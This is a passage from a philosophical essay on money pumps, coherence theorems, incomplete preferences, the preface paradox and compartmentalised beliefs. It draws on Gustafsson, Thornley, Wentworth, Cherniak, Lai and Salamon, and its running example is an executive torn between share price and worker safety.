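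If you know what the dean is planning, you can stop after the first swap. You can see that accepting B would lead you to pay again for A, and you would rather keep C. Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works on people who think ahead. The dean asks for $20 now to confirm contract A. If you refuse, he will offer you B, and if you refuse that too, he will offer you C. If you refuse all three, you keep A without paying.

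You can predict your choices by working backwards from the last offer. There you would take C, since you prefer it to A. Refusing B would therefore get you C, which you like less, so you would take B. Refusing to pay now would get you B, and you prefer A to B even at a cost of $20. So you pay for a contract that you could have kept for nothing, even though you foresaw every step.

In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy regards the lost money as only a symptom of the problem. Whichever contract you choose, you prefer one of the others, so your preferences can't settle the choice even if the dean is honest.

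Compartments can also cost money. Suppose that when the executive meets her finance staff, she is 80 per cent sure the share price will fall back by Friday, but when she meets her plant managers, she trusts the price and is only 30 per cent sure. Someone who attends both meetings could sell her a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if the price falls back, then buy it from her for $30. She would lose $50 whatever happens on Friday. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

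### Can an inconsistent agent avoid losing?

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way she cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and concluded that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes which preferences fit expected utility and doesn't mention losses. The Dutch book results concern losses but apply only to credences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Showing that inconsistent preferences lead to losses therefore requires money pumps, which depend on assumptions that may be false.

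Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. The executive's colleague might have a gap too, if Burgess is right that a safe plant and a high share price may be good in different ways.

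A gap in your preferences seems to make you exploitable. You can take the egg for free now, or wait and then choose between the album and the egg, which will by then cost a dollar. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might wait. You don't prefer the album to the egg at a dollar, so you might then pay a dollar for an egg you could have had for free.

Thornley's answer is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If you have passed up the free egg, you take the album instead of the egg with the charge. You had no preference between those two, so this rule never makes you act against your preferences.

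Gustafsson replied in online comments that the idea is not new and that he had already rejected it in his book. By the second choice, the free egg is gone, and he thinks it gives you no reason to refuse the egg with the charge. He added that avoiding money pumps can't be the whole case for the rule, since you could avoid them just as well by having complete preferences.

Gustafsson may be right about what reason requires, but that doesn't settle whether an agent is competent. An agent who follows Thornley's rule doesn't lose the dollar, even if she has no good reason to follow it. But the rule doesn't help the professor. After refusing to pay and refusing B, he would also have to refuse C, which he prefers to what he has. The case against circular preferences is therefore stronger than the case for complete ones. Robert Aumann, who invented the example of Mr Smith and his wife's operation,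 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes this remark at the start of an attempt to do without the axiom.

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The person with a trump card violates continuity. Even if completeness is granted, the argument for that axiom is the weakest, since Gustafsson himself describes it as only almost a money pump.

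John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, once thought incomplete preferences were harmless, but in *Why Not Subagents?* he argued that they lead to losses. Thornley replied in the comments that this follows only for an agent who judges each trade without looking ahead.

Wentworth later published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which involves no trades and nobody like the dean. Suppose a traveller can move to any of several cities each day and cares only about where she is at the end of the month, but she always stays where she is. If she starts in Oakland and staying is the best thing she can do, no other city can be better than Oakland. The same reasoning applies to every other city, because she would have stayed there too. Her behaviour is therefore the best possible only if she likes all the cities equally.

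The proof leaves out uncertainty, and it works only because Wentworth specifies in advance what the traveller cares about. If the traveller could also care about what she does each day, any behaviour would count as the best possible, as it did for the agent who wants to do exactly what she does. Still, the proof suggests that an agent must make decisions that agree about a distant result to be good at bringing it about. The executive's decisions agree about the share price, and that may be all the consistency she needs to be good at raising it.

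### The price of checking

An agent may be unable to be fully consistent even if she wants to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the consistency axioms. An agent with such a utility function has to approximate.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, objects that philosophers often describe a believer who draws every useful conclusion and notices every conflict. Nobody has the time or memory for that, so by this standard nobody has any beliefs. He proposes minimal rationality instead. To count as having beliefs, a person must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the useful conclusions that follow from them and remove some of the contradictions.

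Cherniak's example is Smith, who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and lights a match to look inside. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, but he was looking for light, so he thought of the match as a lamp. Cherniak thinks that if we said Smith had briefly stopped believing one of these things, we would also have to say that people change their minds back and forth all day, whenever they fail to act on something they know.

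Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould leaves clear spots in a dish of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria aren't growing. They didn't connect the two facts, and Cherniak suggests this was because they had filed the first under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory.

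Cherniak doesn't think the files themselves are a defect. People can think about only six or so things at once, and they can't search everything they know to choose those six. They have to look in one part of memory, which works only if related beliefs are stored together. The person in the earlier example has a thousand beliefs and checks one set of three per second. We can work out what she saves by checking only within files, and what she misses.

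| How she files a thousand beliefs | Sets of three to check | Time needed | Share of all sets she checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 166,167,000 | More than five years | All |
| 10 files of 100 | 1,617,000 | About 19 days | About 1 in 100 |
| 50 files of 20 | 57,000 | About 16 hours | About 1 in 2,900 |

If conflicts were scattered at random, the person with fifty files would miss nearly all of them. She does better only if conflicting beliefs tend to be about the same subject. Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality", though he doesn't claim that people's actual files are the best possible. Too many small files split a mind into unrelated pieces, and a few large sealed ones make it start to resemble two people.

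This partly excuses the executive. It is sensible for her to file what she knows about rumours under forecasting, because that is where she uses it most. But Cherniak also thinks that contradictory beliefs are relevant to each other whatever a person's interests are, and he holds beliefs that a person is actively thinking about to a stricter standard than the rest. So her filing excuses her for not noticing the conflict at first, but it wouldn't excuse her for ignoring it after somebody had pointed it out.

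### The author who expects to be wrong

Sometimes it seems reasonable to hold beliefs even when they obviously conflict. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author believes every claim in her book because she has checked each one. She also writes in the preface that the book must contain at least one mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she seems right to hold each of them.

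In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) argues that the author in the preface paradox isn't inconsistent. If her beliefs are fragmented, he says, the rule that all of a person's beliefs should fit together doesn't apply, because it assumes a single unified system. If they are unified, she has every claim and the evidence for it in view at once, so she has no good reason to believe the preface. Lai compares this to a book with only two claims. If you remember both and why you believe them, it would be absurd to add that one of them is false.

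Neither half of this is convincing. A rule that doesn't apply to Anna can't condemn her, but at least one of her beliefs is still false, whichever fragments they are in. As for the second half, Anna's reason for writing the preface need not be a bad memory. Careful historians make mistakes because some of their evidence is misleading, and having all of it in view wouldn't prevent that. Lai answers that anyone who takes such doubts seriously must also doubt that there is still furniture in the room she has just left, since a thief might have taken it. But a mistake somewhere in a long book is much more likely than a burglary in the last minute.

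Credences make this clearer. Suppose Anna's book contains 300 claims, and she is 99 per cent sure of each, independently of the rest. The probability that they are all true is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

She should therefore be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake. These credences are compatible, and she doesn't need compartments to hold them. A conflict appears only when we round each one up to a plain belief.

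This doesn't help the executive, because the number of beliefs makes a difference. If $n$ claims can't all be true, at least one is false whatever happens, so a coherent person's credences in them must satisfy

$$P(p_1)+P(p_2)+\dots+P(p_n)\le n-1$$

Anna has 301 claims, counting the preface, so her credences could average as much as 99.7 per cent. The executive has three: that the price measures the firm's worth, that a false rumour raised the price on Tuesday, and that the firm's worth didn't change that day. Her credences can average at most 67 per cent, yet she relies on each claim as if she were nearly certain of it. She is like the writer in Lai's example, whose book makes two claims and whose preface says that one of them is false.

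Cherniak reached a similar view in 1983. He argued that the preface becomes more reasonable as the book gets longer. He also thought that a normal adult has so many beliefs that some almost certainly contradict each other already, so admitting that some are false does little further harm.

### Are compartments a fault?

On Cherniak's account, compartments make up for a lack of time and memory. Egan thinks they could be useful even to a mind with unlimited processing power, because perception may give us beliefs before we have checked them, and some of these are false. At a magic show, you seem to see a woman sawn in half. If you believed it for a moment and instantly revised every belief that conflicted with it, you would lose your knowledge of how magic shows work, which you need to correct the mistake. In a compartmentalised mind, this knowledge survives in another compartment.

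Compartmentalising her beliefs may help the executive. If a rising price on the screen immediately makes her feel that the firm is thriving, compartmentalising keeps that feeling from influencing her forecasts. But it also stops her from using those forecasts to correct the feeling.

In the discussion below *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, Anna Salamon quotes a more general version of the argument from a LessWrong reader called rwallace. He compared the mind to a warship, which builders divide into compartments because "it limits the spread of damage".

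In *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), Phil Goetz suggests that getting rid of one false belief can leave a person worse off. He recalls missionaries' stories about people in remote places who, after reading the Bible for the first time, insisted on following Old Testament commandments or expected prayer to cure their diseases. People who grow up in a religion learn from those around them which parts they may ignore, but a new convert has nobody to learn this from and may try to act on all of it. Goetz thinks reasoning can have the same effect, because it can remove the blind spot that kept a bad idea harmless without removing the idea.

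Goetz's evidence is mostly anecdotal. One of his readers suggested another explanation, that changing religion takes zeal, so converts would be zealous even with the usual blind spots. Blind spots can also keep good ideas from having any effect. Goetz mentions that Americans long professed that all people are equal but had blind spots so large that the belief didn't move them to free their slaves.

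Salamon's essay, by contrast, argues that connecting one's beliefs improves action as well as knowledge. When beliefs stay separate, she argues, people keep working towards something that no longer serves their goals. They also avoid thinking about an unpaid bill because it reminds them that they haven't paid it, and avoiding it makes it harder to pay. Her remedies include stating bad news plainly, since more of the mind takes in "Aunt Jane is dead" than "Aunt Jane passed away".

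Another reader objected that some compartments improve performance. A golfer may play better if he pictures a perfect shot and keeps the real odds out of his mind. Salamon replied that aiming at something isn't the same as predicting it. If the golfer expected a hole-in-one, he would bet on it. On this view, he can know the odds while he aims, so he doesn't need a false belief.

She accepted rwallace's warning. Someone who believes in hell but seldom thinks about it will behave fairly normally, she wrote, while someone who works out what the belief implies might let fear of hell govern everything he does. She advised connecting beliefs without letting a new conclusion override what one already knows, including what one knows only through intuition or experience. If the result looks strange, she suggested asking what most people would do and considering doing that.

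### If the executive joined up her beliefs

The executive who scores every option the same way has no conflicting values to reconcile. But suppose she gives the share price ten times its proper weight only when she is deciding budgets. On the factory floor, where she can see the people involved, she gives it its proper weight and treats one injury as being as bad as a five-point fall.

One morning she sees a worker reaching into a running machine. He will be hurt unless she stops the line, but stopping it will delay an order and lower the share price by four points. That afternoon she has to decide whether to make a small repair. Skipping it will raise the share price by one point and injure one person.

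| | The line | The repair | Change in price | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair weight all day | Stops it | Does it | −4 | 0 |
| Fair weight on the floor, ten in the office | Stops it | Skips it | −3 | 1 |
| Weight of ten all day | Lets it run | Skips it | +1 | 2 |

With two compartments, she ends the day with the price down three points and one person hurt. If she had let the line run and done the repair, one person would still have been hurt, but the price wouldn't have fallen. That would have been better by either of her weights. So she has lost something she cares about, even though no one set out to exploit her.

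She can avoid this loss by using either weight consistently all day. Nobody is hurt if she chooses the fair one, but two people are hurt if she chooses ten, which is worse for the workers than her inconsistency was. Connecting her beliefs exposes the distorted value if she settles on the fair weight. If she settles on ten, it spreads that value to a part of her life it hadn't affected before, much like the fear of hell in Salamon's example.

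*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* describes how the second thing happens. Someone becomes convinced that one belief implies another, so she has to accept the other if she keeps the first. The executive might work out that if an injury is worth only half a point in the budget, it is worth only half a point on the factory floor. That reasoning is correct, but it is equally correct to reason that if an injury is worth five points on the floor, it is worth five points in the budget.

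Logic doesn't favour either direction. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right that beliefs about oneself usually prevail, twenty years of devotion to the share price will push her towards ten. Her reaction when she imagines letting the machine run pushes the other way. Goetz suggests that when a conclusion seems repulsive, one may have just reasoned away something that was keeping a bad idea in check. On Salamon's advice, she would also keep that reaction in view and not dismiss it because it conflicts with her budget. After losing his faith, one of Salamon's readers kept his old ethics until he had good reasons to change particular parts, and in the end he changed only the parts that had rested on his religion. An executive who followed his example would go on stopping the line while she reconsidered the repairs.
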